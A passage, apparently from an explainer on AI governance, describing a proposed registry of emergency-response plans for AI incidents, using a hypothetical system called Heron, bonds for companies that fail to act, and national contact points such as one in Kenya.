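3. The authority compares the plans and looks for gaps or conflicts.
4. The participants rehearse the emergencies together and revise their plans.

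For Heron, the cloud company might promise to suspend a customer within two hours of a request from the developer, while the developer might plan to wait for a request from the cloud company. Each plan seems reasonable alone, but anyone who read both would notice that each company was waiting for the other. The authority might also notice that nobody had promised to warn the country under attack.

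Companies could file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Mengesha would reward good plans, perhaps with access to public computing or government contracts, and make companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act. Even with a registry, everyone could still prepare for the wrong emergencies or become falsely confident. Detailed plans would also be valuable to an attacker, so some would be shared only with the participants and the authority. The proposal is untested, and the systems it draws on, such as the international rules for reporting disease outbreaks, took decades to develop and still don't work perfectly.

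Mengesha considers a global registry unrealistic while governments distrust each other. A country could start its own, or two close partners such as Britain and the United States could build one with procedures that let others join later. This is probably the quickest way to begin, but Kenya's hospitals would be among the last to benefit. Governments outside the first registries could ask for something simpler in the meantime. Qiao and colleagues suggest specialist contact points in each country, with agreed criteria for raising the alarm and deadlines for responding. A contact point in Kenya could alert the developer and cloud company without knowing how Heron works.
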